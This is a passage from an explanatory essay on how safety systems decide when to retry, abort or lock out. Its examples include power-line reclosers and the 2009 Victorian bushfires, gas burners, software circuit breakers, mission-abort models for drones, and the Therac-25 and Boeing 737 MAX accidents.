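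The text published by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) requires the system to switch off at the end of this manoeuvre. The car may not move away without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until after a new "engine start/run cycle". UNECE kept this rule when it raised the system's maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* records that in September 2024 a UN working party agreed to consider rewording the condition for reactivation so that it did not depend on a particular technology.

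The rule is different for an *emergency manoeuvre*, in which the car brakes hard or swerves to avoid an imminent collision. Although this is more violent than a minimum-risk manoeuvre, it causes no lockout. The system must continue to operate afterwards, and the car may even drive off by itself from a standstill. This is reasonable because the danger was outside the car, such as another driver cutting in, and the system's sensors can detect when it has passed. A minimum-risk manoeuvre, by contrast, usually means that the driver did not respond or that something in the car has failed, and resuming would depend on the same driver and equipment.

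Restarting the engine provides little information about what went wrong, but it requires someone to act. Before the system will activate, the driver must be belted in and available, a self-check must succeed, and there must be no fault that affects safe operation. A driver who had fallen asleep could meet these conditions and then fall asleep again.

### Power-line reclosers

Some devices retry a few times before they lock out, much as some coding agents stop after a set number of denials (refusals by a permission check). A *recloser*, a switch on a power line, cuts the current when it detects a fault, waits, and then restores the current. If the fault is still there, it cuts the current again. It commonly tries to restore the current up to three times before it locks out.

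*Electricity-caused fire*, from the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's inquiry into the Australian fires of 7 February 2009, reports that 70 to 75% of faults in a year are transient. A recloser can clear these in seconds. Without one, customers may lose power for one to three hours while a crew travels to the site, replaces a fuse and patrols the line.

A persistent fault, such as a fallen wire, makes the same retries dangerous. At Kilmore East, a wire broke on a line that served just 20 customers. The recloser restored the current three times, so hot plasma shot from the wire four times, for 3.6 seconds in total. Without the retries, the plasma would have lasted 0.2 seconds. The resulting fire killed 119 people, and expert witnesses thought it probably would not have started with reclosing disabled.

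Four bursts lasted 18 times as long as one because the later bursts were longer. The distributor, SP AusNet, generally set this type of recloser to trip quickly twice and then slowly twice. If the quick trips took 0.2 seconds each, the slow ones must have averaged 1.6 seconds. A slow trip gives fuses further along the line time to cut off only the damaged part, so fewer customers lose power. In dry grass, it also gives a fire more time to start.

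Retries are also less likely to work on dangerous days. On 7 February, only 85 of 264 faults (32%) on SP AusNet's three-phase network were transient. That was one exceptional day, but five years of data from Powercor, another distributor, show a smaller drop in the success rate of reclosing, from 70% on ordinary days to 53% on days when the authorities had banned all outdoor fires.

A version of the arm's stopping rule shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that reclosing works, *V* the value of restoring the power, *h* the chance that a failed try starts a fire, and *L* the loss from that fire. Ignoring other costs, reclosing is worthwhile if

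*h* < (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (*V* / *L*)

The first fraction is about 2.3 when *s* is 0.7 and about 0.47 when *s* is 0.32, so the highest acceptable chance of fire falls by about 80%, even if the other values stay the same. With Powercor's figures, it falls by about half. On a hot, windy day, *h* and *L* are also much higher, so the same fault signal should lead to fewer retries.

The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission recommended two restrictions:

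- On single-wire rural lines, distributors should disable reclosing for the six most dangerous weeks of each fire season.
- On the larger 22-kilovolt lines, they should allow only one reclose before lockout on days of total fire ban.

The rules differ partly for practical reasons. Workers had to adjust more than 1,000 single-wire reclosers by hand, so changing them all for each dangerous day was impractical. Distributors could adjust most of the larger lines' reclosers remotely. The larger lines also supplied hospitals and water pumps. A single try would clear most transient faults while at least halving the energy released by a persistent one.

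Victoria later installed more than 1,700 newer reclosers on single-wire lines, according to the Victorian Government's *Powerline Bushfire Safety Program*. The World Energy Council's *Victorian Bushfires* (2019) describes reclosers that, on total fire ban days, disconnect the power after a single operation.

### Gas burners

A gas burner's controller opens the gas valve, makes a spark and checks for a flame. If there is no flame within a few seconds, it closes the valve. It may then try again, but after a fixed number of failed attempts it locks out until someone presses a reset button.

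Each failed trial leaves unburnt gas behind. Suppose a burner releases 0.2 litres of gas per second into a 40-litre chamber, and each trial lasts 5 seconds. One failed trial adds a litre, or about 2.5% of the chamber's volume. A second would bring the total to about 5%, roughly the concentration at which natural gas in air can explode. Unless the chamber is ventilated, the controller should allow only one trial.

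A fan can make another ignition trial safer by clearing gas from the chamber first. If the gas and air mix evenly, blowing in *n* times the chamber's volume of fresh air leaves a fraction e⁻ⁿ of the gas. Four volumes would leave about 2% of it, reducing the concentration from 2.5% to about 0.05%. The controller still needs a limit on the number of trials, because a blocked flue could keep the fan from clearing the gas, and repeated failures suggest a fault that another spark won't fix.

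The danger of a retry depends heavily on the weather for the recloser, and for the burner it also depends on how many trials came before. The arm's stopping rule assumed that every push from a safe state carried the same risk, so it would underestimate the danger of a burner's later trials.

A person can also defeat the burner's lockout by resetting it repeatedly without investigating the fault. If each reset allows three more trials, four resets allow twelve.

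### The software circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker blocks calls to a failing service and normally resets itself. While it is *closed*, calls go through. When failures pass a threshold, it becomes *open* and rejects calls immediately. After a delay, it becomes *half-open* and lets a few calls through as a test. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* recommends ordinary retries for faults that soon correct themselves and a circuit breaker for faults that may take much longer to clear. Fowler writes in *Circuit Breaker* that some errors are normal failures and should not trip the breaker.

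An automatic reset is reasonable here because the breaker mainly guards against overload. Waiting gives the service time to recover, and a few test calls add little load. A failed test call usually just produces one more error message, while a test push on a wedged plug could break the socket. A breaker in front of a service that moved machinery or paid out money would need a stricter rule.

The breaker can still do harm by blocking too much. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database that splits its records alphabetically by name across three servers. A surge in traffic from people named Aaron overloads the server for names from A to H, while the other two work normally. If the breaker treats the whole database as down, people whose records are on the other two servers lose a service that was working for them. If it doesn't, it gives the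 overloaded server no relief.

Suppose three servers each receive a third of the calls, and every call to one of them fails. A breaker set to trip at a 25% failure rate would also block the two-thirds of calls that would have succeeded, and one set to 50% would never trip. Brooker explains that a useful breaker has to predict whether a particular call will work, and that the client often knows too little about the service to do that. The service could report which part is overloaded, and the client could keep a separate breaker for each part, but this would make both the service and the client more complicated.

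A physical lockout also has to cover the right area. If the arm's plug wedged because of a bent contact in the socket, only that socket needs a lockout. But if a bent gripper finger tilted the plug, every socket is at risk and the whole arm should stay stopped. Locking out the whole arm is safer until someone knows the cause.

### What the clearing authority needs to know

A reset should depend on evidence that the retry loop did not have. Without new evidence, a manual reset is just another retry. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had this weakness because its operators could resume after some stops by pressing a single key.

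| Lockout | What lifts it | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency stop** | A person releases the button, and a separate command starts the machine. | An inspection for the cause |
| **Automated lane keeping** | The driver restarts the vehicle and activates the system. | The driver is available and the system's checks succeed. |
| **Power-line recloser** | A crew restores the power. | A patrol of the line |
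| **Gas burner** | A person presses reset. | None, unless that person checks the burner |
| **Software circuit breaker** | A delay ends and test calls succeed. | The results of the test calls |

The line patrol is valuable because a recloser detects only current and can't distinguish a fallen wire from a branch that touched the line and blew away. The crew can see the difference without sending more current through the wire.

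The value of an inspection can be estimated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one abort in five leaves a damaged socket. A technician who resets the arm without looking leaves the chance of damage at 20%. If an inspection finds 95% of damaged sockets and never rejects a sound one, the chance that a socket is damaged after passing is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

Whoever clears a stop also needs to be free to act on the evidence. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission argued that distributors alone should not decide when to disable reclosing, partly because they had financial incentives to keep the power on. Paul Adams, a former SP AusNet manager, told the inquiry that the decision was easy on bushfire safety grounds, but that he would make the opposite choice in customers' interests. A factory would face the same conflict if the manager who cleared the arm's aborts earned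 a bonus for output.

### When nobody is available

A lockout can last much longer than the danger. If the arm fills 100 sockets an hour, aborts at two in the morning, and stays locked until a technician arrives at eight, 600 sockets go unfilled.

Waiting can itself be dangerous. A power cut during a bushfire can stop water pumps and communications, which is one reason to allow a single reclose on the larger lines. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission advised distributors to warn customers before disabling reclosing on the single-wire lines, so that customers' fire plans would not depend on mains electricity.

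Long waits also tempt operators to bypass the protection. Victoria has since installed devices that limit the current from certain faults, but they can also make the supply less reliable. In its *Decision paper and statement of reasons* (2024), Energy Safe Victoria tells distributors not to rely on bypassing or disabling these devices as a long-term solution. It expects them to install compatible reclosers and fault-locating equipment, among other improvements. Knowing where a fault is should shorten the patrol, though the patrol is still needed.

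The arm's designer could shorten the wait in a similar way. A technician on call could examine photographs of the socket from home, although a photograph might not show a hairline crack. The designer could also approve a limited recovery in advance, as Opportunity's operators did. After an abort, the arm could release the plug, leaving it in the socket, and hold its empty gripper in front of a separate camera. If the fingers were straight and the force sensor measured a known weight correctly, the arm could continue with other boards. The wedged socket would stay locked out until the technician arrived, and a second abort that night would stop the whole arm.

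## Choosing the abort threshold

The arm's force limit can be set anywhere between 33 and 45 newtons, because a lower limit would stop good pushes and a higher one would act too late to prevent damage to the socket. Many systems have no such range. A drone flying through electrical interference becomes more likely to crash with every burst, and no single burst marks the point where the flight becomes unsafe. Whoever sets its abort condition has to choose between losing more drones and abandoning more deliveries.

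Reliability engineers call a rule for making this choice a *mission-abort policy*. A *mission* is the whole job, which may take several attempts. Modelling these policies has become a field of its own, which *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023) reviews.

### Finishing the job or keeping the system

The *mission success probability*, *R*, is the chance that the system completes its mission. The *survival probability* is 1 − *U*, where *U* is the chance that the mission destroys the system.

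To weigh the two against each other, Levitin, Finkelstein and Huang (2019), in *Optimal Abort Rules for Multiattempt Missions*, put a cost on each bad outcome. If a failed mission costs *C*<sub>F</sub> and a destroyed system costs a further *C*<sub>L</sub>, then

expected loss = *C*<sub>F</sub> × (1 − *R*) + *C*<sub>L</sub> × *U*

The best policy under this formula has the lowest expected loss. They also give an alternative that needs no loss values: make *R* as high as possible while keeping *U* below a fixed limit.

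An abort policy can greatly reduce the share of missions completed. *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature* (Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein, 2025) studies systems that abort after a set number of their components have failed. Suppose a drone has three flight computers and needs two of them to stay in the air. Each computer has an independent 10% chance of failing during the mission. If the drone never aborts, it completes the mission as long as at least two computers last, which happens 97.2% of the time. If it turns back at the first computer failure, it completes the mission only when all three last, which happens 72.9% of the time.

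The cautious policy lowers the chance of success by 24 percentage points. It removes only part of the 2.8% chance of losing the drone, because another computer may fail on the way home. Aborting is therefore worthwhile only if the drone is worth at least nine times as much as the mission.

### Aborting in order to succeed later

That comparison allows only one attempt, so every abort is a failed mission. If the system can try again, an abort may raise the chance of eventual success.

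Suppose the arm's plug has tilted halfway into the socket. If the arm keeps pushing, the plug goes in 40% of the time and breaks the socket the other 60%. If the arm stops and a technician pulls the plug out, the socket survives 90% of the time. If it does, a fresh attempt with a straightened plug succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise breaks the socket. Stopping therefore leads to a seated plug 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7), compared with 40% for pushing on.

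If there is no time for a second attempt, stopping gives no chance of success at all. Whether to stop then depends on the costs. In the table, a broken socket costs 100, and the last two columns compare two costs for failing to seat the plug:

| | Plug seated | Socket broken | Expected loss if failing costs 100 | Expected loss if failing costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep pushing** | 40% | 60% | 120 | 180 |
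| **Stop, then try again** | 63% | 37% | 74 | 111 |
| **Stop for good** | 0% | 10% | 110 | 210 |

Stopping is better than continuing whenever a second attempt is possible, whatever the penalties. If no second attempt is possible, stopping is slightly better at the lower penalty for failure, but continuing is better at the higher one.

*Optimal Abort Rules for Multiattempt Missions*, by Levitin, Finkelstein and Huang, makes the same point for missions in general. Aborting can raise the chance of success only when the mission allows more than one attempt, because it can save the system for another try. In one of the paper's examples, aborting gives the best chance of completing the mission even if losing the system doesn't otherwise matter.

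The gain depends on what happens between attempts. An abort raises the chance of success only if

chance of saving the system × chance that a fresh attempt succeeds > chance that continuing succeeds

For the tilted plug, the fresh attempt must have more than a 44% chance of success, because 0.9 × 0.44 is about 0.4. Its chance is 70% only because the technician has straightened the plug. If the arm pulled the plug out and pushed it back at the same angle, the chance might be no better than before, and the abort would have achieved nothing. Levitin and his co-authors assume that repairs restore the system completely, though they note that each repair may leave it weaker.

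### A rule for repeated attempts

The rule for repeated attempts sets two numbers for each attempt. The system aborts attempt *j* at its *m*<sub>j</sub>-th *shock* (a damaging event, such as a burst of interference), but only if that shock occurs within a time *ξ*<sub>j</sub> of the attempt's start. After that time, the system continues regardless of further shocks, because it is close to finishing and returning would take a long time. The rule is more cautious when *m*<sub>j</sub> is lower and *ξ*<sub>j</sub> is longer.

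*Multi-attempt missions with multiple rescue options* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024) applies the rule to a delivery drone. The drone has to carry three containers 120 km at 80 km/h, which takes an hour and a half. Shocks arrive at random, at an average of five an hour. The drone has a 97% chance of surviving the first, but each shock multiplies the chance of surviving the next by 0.93 because the filter that protects the drone's electronics overheats.

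If the drone turns back, it can fly home at the same height, or drop some of its containers at a cost of 6 each. A lighter drone flies faster and higher, where shocks are less frequent. At the base it gets a new filter and replacement containers, and it can set off again if it still has time to deliver within 2.5 hours of the first take-off. Losing the drone and its load costs 130, and failing to deliver costs 700. A search program found these rules:

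| Most flights possible | Best rule found | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Never turn back. | 625.58 |
| **2** | On the first flight, turn back at the first shock if it comes in the first 20% of the flight. On the second, never turn back. | 616.45 |
| **3** | On the first two flights, turn back at the first shock in the first 20%. On the third, never turn back. | 609.75 |
| **5** | The same for the first two flights. On the third and fourth, turn back only in the first 10%. On the fifth, never turn back. | 603.89 |

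The drone turns back early in the flight because it gives up little progress by doing so. Under the stated parameters, a drone with a new filter has about a 22% chance of completing the flight, and a shock just after take-off reduces this to about 16%. The base is still close, so it makes sense to go back and change the filter. Halfway through the flight, the base is as far away as the destination, and a drone that turned back would reach the base too late to start again.

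The drone never turns back on its last possible flight, because another abort would make the 700 penalty certain. Flying on might avoid the penalty, and the drone itself is worth only 130.

The published loss for a single flight implies a success rate of about 25%, not 22%, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact cut-offs. Allowing five flights instead of one reduces the expected loss by only 3.5%, and more than a third of that reduction requires a rule that changes from flight to flight. When Levitin and colleagues required the same rule on every flight, the best rule for a two-flight mission was never to turn back, which made the second flight useless.

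With a penalty of 100 for failing to deliver, the best rule is much more cautious. The drone turns back at any shock in the first half of the flight, even on its last attempt. The expected loss is 110.90 with one flight and rises to 136.07 with five, because every extra flight is another chance to crash.

*Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) divides the expected loss by the cost of a failed mission. A result above 1 means that the mission shouldn't start, even with an abort policy, because not flying costs exactly 1 on this scale. The result is 1.11 for the cautious drone, which should therefore stay on the ground, and 0.89 for the single flight with the 700 penalty.

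In a second delivery problem, the abort threshold rises more gradually. In *Optimal system loading and aborting in additive multi-attempt missions* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2024), an aircraft has up to seven flights to deliver ten units of goods, and each undelivered unit costs 300. The aircraft turns back after one shock on the first three flights, two shocks on the next two, and four on the sixth, but only during the first tenth of each outward flight. On the seventh flight it never turns back. It also carries the lightest load on every flight but the last.

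When several aircraft share a mission, the number left also matters. *Optimal aborting rule in multi-attempt missions performed by multicomponent systems* (Levitin, Finkelstein and Xiang, 2020) found that the rule with the lowest expected loss depended on both the attempt number and the number of components starting that attempt.

### Faulty signals and limited help

The drone's rule relies on an accurate count of shocks. In *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors*, Levitin and Xing (2026) model detectors that can miss real shocks or report false ones, and a shock counts only if enough detectors agree. In a hypothetical case where each of three detectors misses 10% of shocks and two must agree, the group misses 2.8%. This assumes that the detectors fail independently, which they may not if they share a circuit that overheats.

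Other systems give only indirect signs of their condition. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) considers a system whose operator must infer from imperfect signals whether it is normal, defective or failed. The paper argues that simple rules, such as treating the system as defective once a warning arrives and aborting if enough of the mission remains, are easy to use but fall short of the best trade-off. Under its assumptions, the best policy needs a lower and an upper limit instead of a single cut-off. The paper also notes that an abort may be unnecessary if it takes longer than finishing the mission, since the system can fail during the abort too.

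Help may also be unavailable. Levitin and Finkelstein's 2026 model has two drones and one technician, who must steer a drone home by remote control after an abort. If the second drone reaches its abort count while the technician is busy with the first, it has to keep flying. If the technician becomes free too late, the drone tries to complete the delivery. A factory with ten robot arms and one technician has a similar shortage, but a stopped arm can usually wait without added danger.

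Two more papers relax other assumptions. *Minimizing expected losses in multi-component missions with task reduction and abort options* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) allows a component to reduce its task instead of abandoning it. *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2026) allows the cost of losing the system to vary between phases of the mission. Both changes are realistic, since an arm with a gripper that may be faulty could fill only the sturdier sockets, and breaking a socket costs more once the board carries expensive parts.

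All of these models need numbers for how often danger arises and how much damage it does. Levitin and Finkelstein suggest estimating them from past records, expert judgement or stress tests. Records should accumulate quickly for a drone that meets five shocks an hour, but a danger that appears once in hundreds of attempts is much harder to measure.

### Measuring a rare danger

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, show how hard it is to choose an abort threshold for robot programs in simulation. They had a language model write programs for a two-armed robot to do jobs such as stacking bowls on a cluttered table. They then tested each finished program on 100 new arrangements of the table. To pass, a program had to succeed at least 95 times with no safety aborts. The simulator triggered an abort if, for example, the robot dropped an object off the table or pushed one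 out of the work area.

In the main set of 20 exams, 12 programs reached 95 successes, but five of those failed because of aborts alone. Bai and colleagues ran four of the five on 300 more arrangements:

| Program | Aborts in the exam (100 runs) | Aborts in the repeat (300 runs) | Successes in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phone on a stand** | 1 | 0 | 96.7% |
| **Mug on a rack** | 1 | 3 | 96.7% |
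| **Two bowls, first program** | 2 | 11 | 96.0% |
| **Two bowls, second program** | 4 | 8 | 96.0% |

The four programs have nearly identical success rates, but their abort rates range from nearly zero to between 3 and 4%. Someone who looked only at success would have rated them as equal. The exam measured aborts separately, but 100 runs were too few to measure them well. The phone and mug programs each aborted once during the exam, and only the mug program aborted again afterward.

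If a program's true abort rate is *r*, it completes *n* independent runs without an abort with probability

P(no aborts) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

A program that aborts on 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing a 100-run test with no aborts. The chance is 13% if it aborts on 2% of runs, and about 5% if it aborts on 3%. A clean result therefore proves little about the abort rate. The usual 95% interval after 100 clean runs extends up to 3.6%, because a program with that abort rate would still pass 2.5% of the time.

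One program passed its exam by stacking two bowls without aborting. But in later tests on 50 new arrangements, it aborted once when it ran alone and twice when a cheap language model directed it.

More testing can improve the estimate without removing the danger. In three further attempts at stacking three bowls, Bai and colleagues gave the language model the results of 128 practice arrangements after each revision. In one attempt the model cut the aborts from 36 to 4, but no revised program had fewer than four in practice, and the final versions aborted 8, 5 and 3 times in their exams. Bai and colleagues suspect that the aborts are partly due to the robot's motion planner, which ignores objects on the table when it plans a path, but they have not tested this.

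The recommended approach is to set a maximum abort rate and require the upper end of the interval to fall below it. For a maximum of 1%, a program would need about 370 runs without an abort. In simulation, the extra runs require few resources.

The real arm would need many pushes to show that a retry was safe enough. The stopping rule for retries valued a seated plug at 100, a push at −5 and ruined equipment at −10,000. After one failure, the next push had a 38.2% chance of success, so it was worth making only if the chance of harm was below about 0.33%. To show with the same confidence that the chance was that low, the arm would need about 1,100 retries without harm. If one first push in 20 missed, it would have to make about 22,000 first pushes to get that many retries.

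### Whether one calculation could replace both tests

The expected-loss formula in the mission-abort models already includes both a failed mission and a destroyed system, so an abort condition that tests safety separately from success may seem redundant.

The stopping rule for retries can also do this, since it already forbids every push once the chance of harm rises from 0.001 to 0.01. If the controller raised its estimate of that chance whenever the force rose, the rule alone would allow harmless retries and prevent dangerous ones.

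A fixed force limit also reflects an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. An engineer who sets it at 40 newtons instead of 45 accepts more needless stops in return for fewer broken sockets. To use the expected-loss formula, the engineer at least has to assign a loss to each.

One reply is that the controller doesn't know the chance of harm well enough. A hundred harmless retries would be consistent with any chance from zero to 3.6%, and so with an expected loss from harm of 0 to 360, a range that would support either retrying or stopping.

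Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the objection, because the formula can use the average chance of harm. If that chance is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01, the average is 0.0055, and a push has to be worth at least 60. The second push is worth 38.2, so the arm rightly stops, although it would retry if the chance were known to be 0.001.

The reply is stronger after something unexpected, such as a wedged plug, because the 0.001 figure applied only to ordinary pushes. To compute a sensible average, the controller would need a list of the dangers that were now possible and the probability of each. To set a force limit, engineers only need to know roughly what force breaks a socket, which they can measure by breaking a few on a bench.

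Another reply is that a high enough value of success makes the stopping rule allow a dangerous push, even though nobody has learned anything new about the socket, as the earlier example of the urgent order showed. Likewise, in the delivery drone's rule, raising the penalty for failure from 100 to 700 removed the abort from the last flight.

But a high value on success is sometimes correct. If the drone were carrying blood to a patient who would otherwise die, it might be right to risk a 130-unit aircraft on the last flight. The reply therefore leaves room for accepting a high risk, but it does show that the value assigned to success shouldn't automatically override a stop, especially when the person who sets that value doesn't bear the loss. In the published example, the cost of a crash includes the drone and its containers but not harm to anyone underneath.

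The ceiling on *U* deals with this better than a larger *C*<sub>L</sub>, because raising the value of success does not raise the ceiling. With a ceiling of 50%, the arm with the tilted plug could stop and try again, which has a 37% chance of breaking the socket, but it could not keep pushing, which has a 60% chance, however urgent the order. A ceiling of 5%, however, would rule out all three choices, since even stopping for good breaks the socket 10% of the time. The designer would then have to prevent the situation, perhaps by checking the plug's angle before the push.

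Expected loss is still a good way to choose a threshold. The drone's designers calculate it before the flight, when they have time to check the data and debate the size of the losses. In flight, the drone only counts shocks and tracks the time. The arm's engineers could choose its force limit in the same way and prevent the controller from changing it during a push.

The case for a separate condition is weaker when the harm is small, familiar and easy to reverse. A program that repeats a request to read a web page mostly risks adding a little load to the server, and the program's owners may have records of millions of earlier requests. A single calculation of harms and benefits may be enough there, but it isn't enough for a wedged plug, because the controller has poor evidence about the danger and can't undo the damage.

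## What goes wrong when the conditions are set badly

A designer can set the arm's conditions badly in five ways. The numbers in the table are invented, and the sensors, speeds and breaking force are the same as before.

| Error | Effect | Plug and socket |
|---|---|---|
| **Tolerance too tight** | Needless retries | The controller accepts only readings within 0.1 mm of full depth. It rejects 84% of the plugs that stop 0.2 mm short, all of which are good. |
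| **Tolerance too loose** | Bad results accepted | The controller accepts anything within 2 mm, including connectors that will shake loose. |
| **Abort too sensitive** | Nuisance stops | The force limit is 20 newtons, but ordinary pushes reach 30. The arm keeps stopping to wait for a technician. |
| **Abort too lax** | Missed stops | The limit is 55 newtons. The force can reach 70 before the arm comes to rest, and the socket breaks at 60. |
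| **Danger treated as a failure** | Dangerous retries | The limit is a sensible 45 newtons, but the controller reports "failed" and uses its remaining attempts on a wedged plug. |

Making both tests as strict as possible doesn't avoid these errors. A tight tolerance leads to more pushes, each with a small chance of harm, and a low force limit may stop the arm so often that someone disconnects the sensor.

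A designer can correct a bad tolerance or force limit by changing a number. But if the controller treats a danger as a failure to retry, the arm will push a wedged plug again even when the sensor and the force limit work correctly.

### The Therac-25's two kinds of stop

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines.

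The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved different equipment into the beam's path for each. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. If the turntable was in the wrong position, a highly concentrated beam could reach the patient.

When the software detected a fault, it stopped the treatment in one of two ways. A *treatment suspend* locked the operator out until they reset the whole machine. After a *treatment pause*, the operator could resume with the same settings by pressing the P key. The software allowed a generous five of these retries before it suspended the treatment.

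On 26 July 1985, a patient at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her 24th treatment. The machine stopped after five seconds, and its display showed "no dose" and a treatment pause. The operator pressed P to continue, and the same thing happened. The patient received five exposures before the machine suspended the treatment. An AECL technician later estimated her total dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 for a typical treatment. The patient died of her cancer that November, but if she had lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose.

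If the five exposures were equal, each gave her about 3,000 rads, and stopping after the first would have spared her four-fifths of the overdose. When a machine has run for five seconds and reads "no dose", it could mean that the treatment fell short, which would justify a retry, or that the machine can no longer measure the dose. Because the outcome was unknown, the software should have barred another exposure until someone had checked.

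The accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986 began with a typing error. The operator entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected it, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed a treatment pause and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P, and it stopped again with the same message.

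The patient had felt heat and what seemed like an electric shock at the first exposure, and he was getting up to find help when the second began. The operator could not see or hear him because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the possible dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months after the accident.

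An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose had been either too high or too low. An underdosed patient may need more radiation, but more could kill an overdosed one. An error code that covers both conditions should therefore always suspend treatment.

### What the pause did and did not cause

Replacing the pauses with suspends would have reduced the harm but not prevented the first overdose in each accident. Three weeks after the March accident, the same operator in Tyler saw Malfunction 54 again. This time the intercom was working and she heard a loud noise, so she went straight to the patient. He died three weeks later from that single exposure.

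The pause made a larger difference at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The console showed no dose, so the operator pressed P to resume treatment and exposed the patient a second time. The prescription was for 86 rads in total. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested 4,000 to 5,000 rads per exposure, so the retry would have roughly doubled the overdose.

Suspending a treatment is also of little use if nobody finds the fault. In Hamilton, the machine suspended the treatment after the fifth pause, but the service technician found nothing wrong and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

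The overdoses in Tyler and Yakima began with software faults. In Tyler, the operator had corrected her typing error during the roughly 8 seconds the software took to set the machine's magnets. One part of the program registered the change and another missed it, so the turntable and the beam were set for different treatments. In Yakima, a counter with a maximum of 255 rolled over to zero. A zero made the program skip its check of the turntable, and it turned on the beam with the turntable in the wrong position. Nobody established the cause in Hamilton. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault, and Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely.

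The low dose readings had a different cause. The chambers that measured the radiation could saturate, meaning the dose exceeded what they could register. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memorandum noted that the software did not warn the operator when this happened. A suspend would have stopped the operator from acting on a false reading but would not have corrected it.

The messages made the danger harder to recognise. Many consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Operators had also learned to expect harmless stops. One involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If nearly every stop is harmless and pressing P nearly always works, it is a natural habit, even for a careful operator.

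An older model, the Therac-20, had the same data-entry fault as the Therac-25 in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, the fault blew fuses as often as three times a week when new students used the machine, but it did not give anyone an overdose because independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied mainly on software for that protection.

### A retry limit in place of an abort

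After the Hamilton accident, AECL told US users to stop treatment if they saw the same error with an incorrect dose. This was a sensible abort condition, but once AECL had modified the turntable's switches, it told users they could return to normal procedures.

Any retry limit above zero is unsafe if a single retry can kill. In November 1985 the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment. AECL instead reduced the maximum number of retries from five to three. The lower limit might have spared the Hamilton patient some of her exposures, but it could not help in Tyler, where the operator pressed P only once.

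In late 1986, after both Tyler accidents, AECL still wanted to keep the pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt malfunctions. The FDA objected that these were safety stops, and AECL's final plan made every interruption related to dose measurement a suspend.

AECL also made the machine stop faster. The software had waited for three consecutive high readings, which took 300 milliseconds, before it shut off the beam. That was long enough to deliver an enormous dose, so the condition was too slow as well as wrongly classified. The revised software stopped the beam after one high reading, and AECL added a hardware circuit that could stop it independently. Under AECL's first plan, only administrative staff would have been able to reset this circuit, not the person trying to finish the treatment.

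### The Boeing 737 MAX

An operator had to request each retry on the Therac-25, but software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeated a dangerous action while the pilots were trying to counter it.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It did this when a sensor indicated a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), reviewed the system after two fatal crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.

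In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software MCAS acted on a false reading from one sensor. The pilots could counter it with a switch that moved the stabiliser back. Their correction was evidence that something was wrong, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. Repeated commands could therefore move it so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, another control surface on the tail.

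Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) quotes an international review panel's finding that, before the crashes, Boeing judged several false activations to be no worse than one. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing assumed that the pilots would return the stabiliser to a balanced position after each activation. This assumption failed in the crashes because each activation could start from a worse position than the last.

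The redesign changed both the conditions for acting and the number of times MCAS could act:

| Change | Type of rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **MCAS compares two sensors.** | Abort condition | A false reading from one sensor should not move the stabiliser. |
| **MCAS can act only once for each high angle it detects.** | Retry limit of one attempt | MCAS cannot act again until the measured angle has returned to a low value. |
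| **MCAS stops before the stabiliser has moved too far.** | Limit on the action's effect | The pilots keep enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. |
| **A monitor checks the two flight computers' commands.** | Abort condition | The monitor shuts down faulty stabiliser commands. |

The sensor comparison is also a precondition, because it can keep MCAS from acting at all. It resembles the rovers' rule for an unknown tilt, since the true angle is uncertain when the two sensors disagree.

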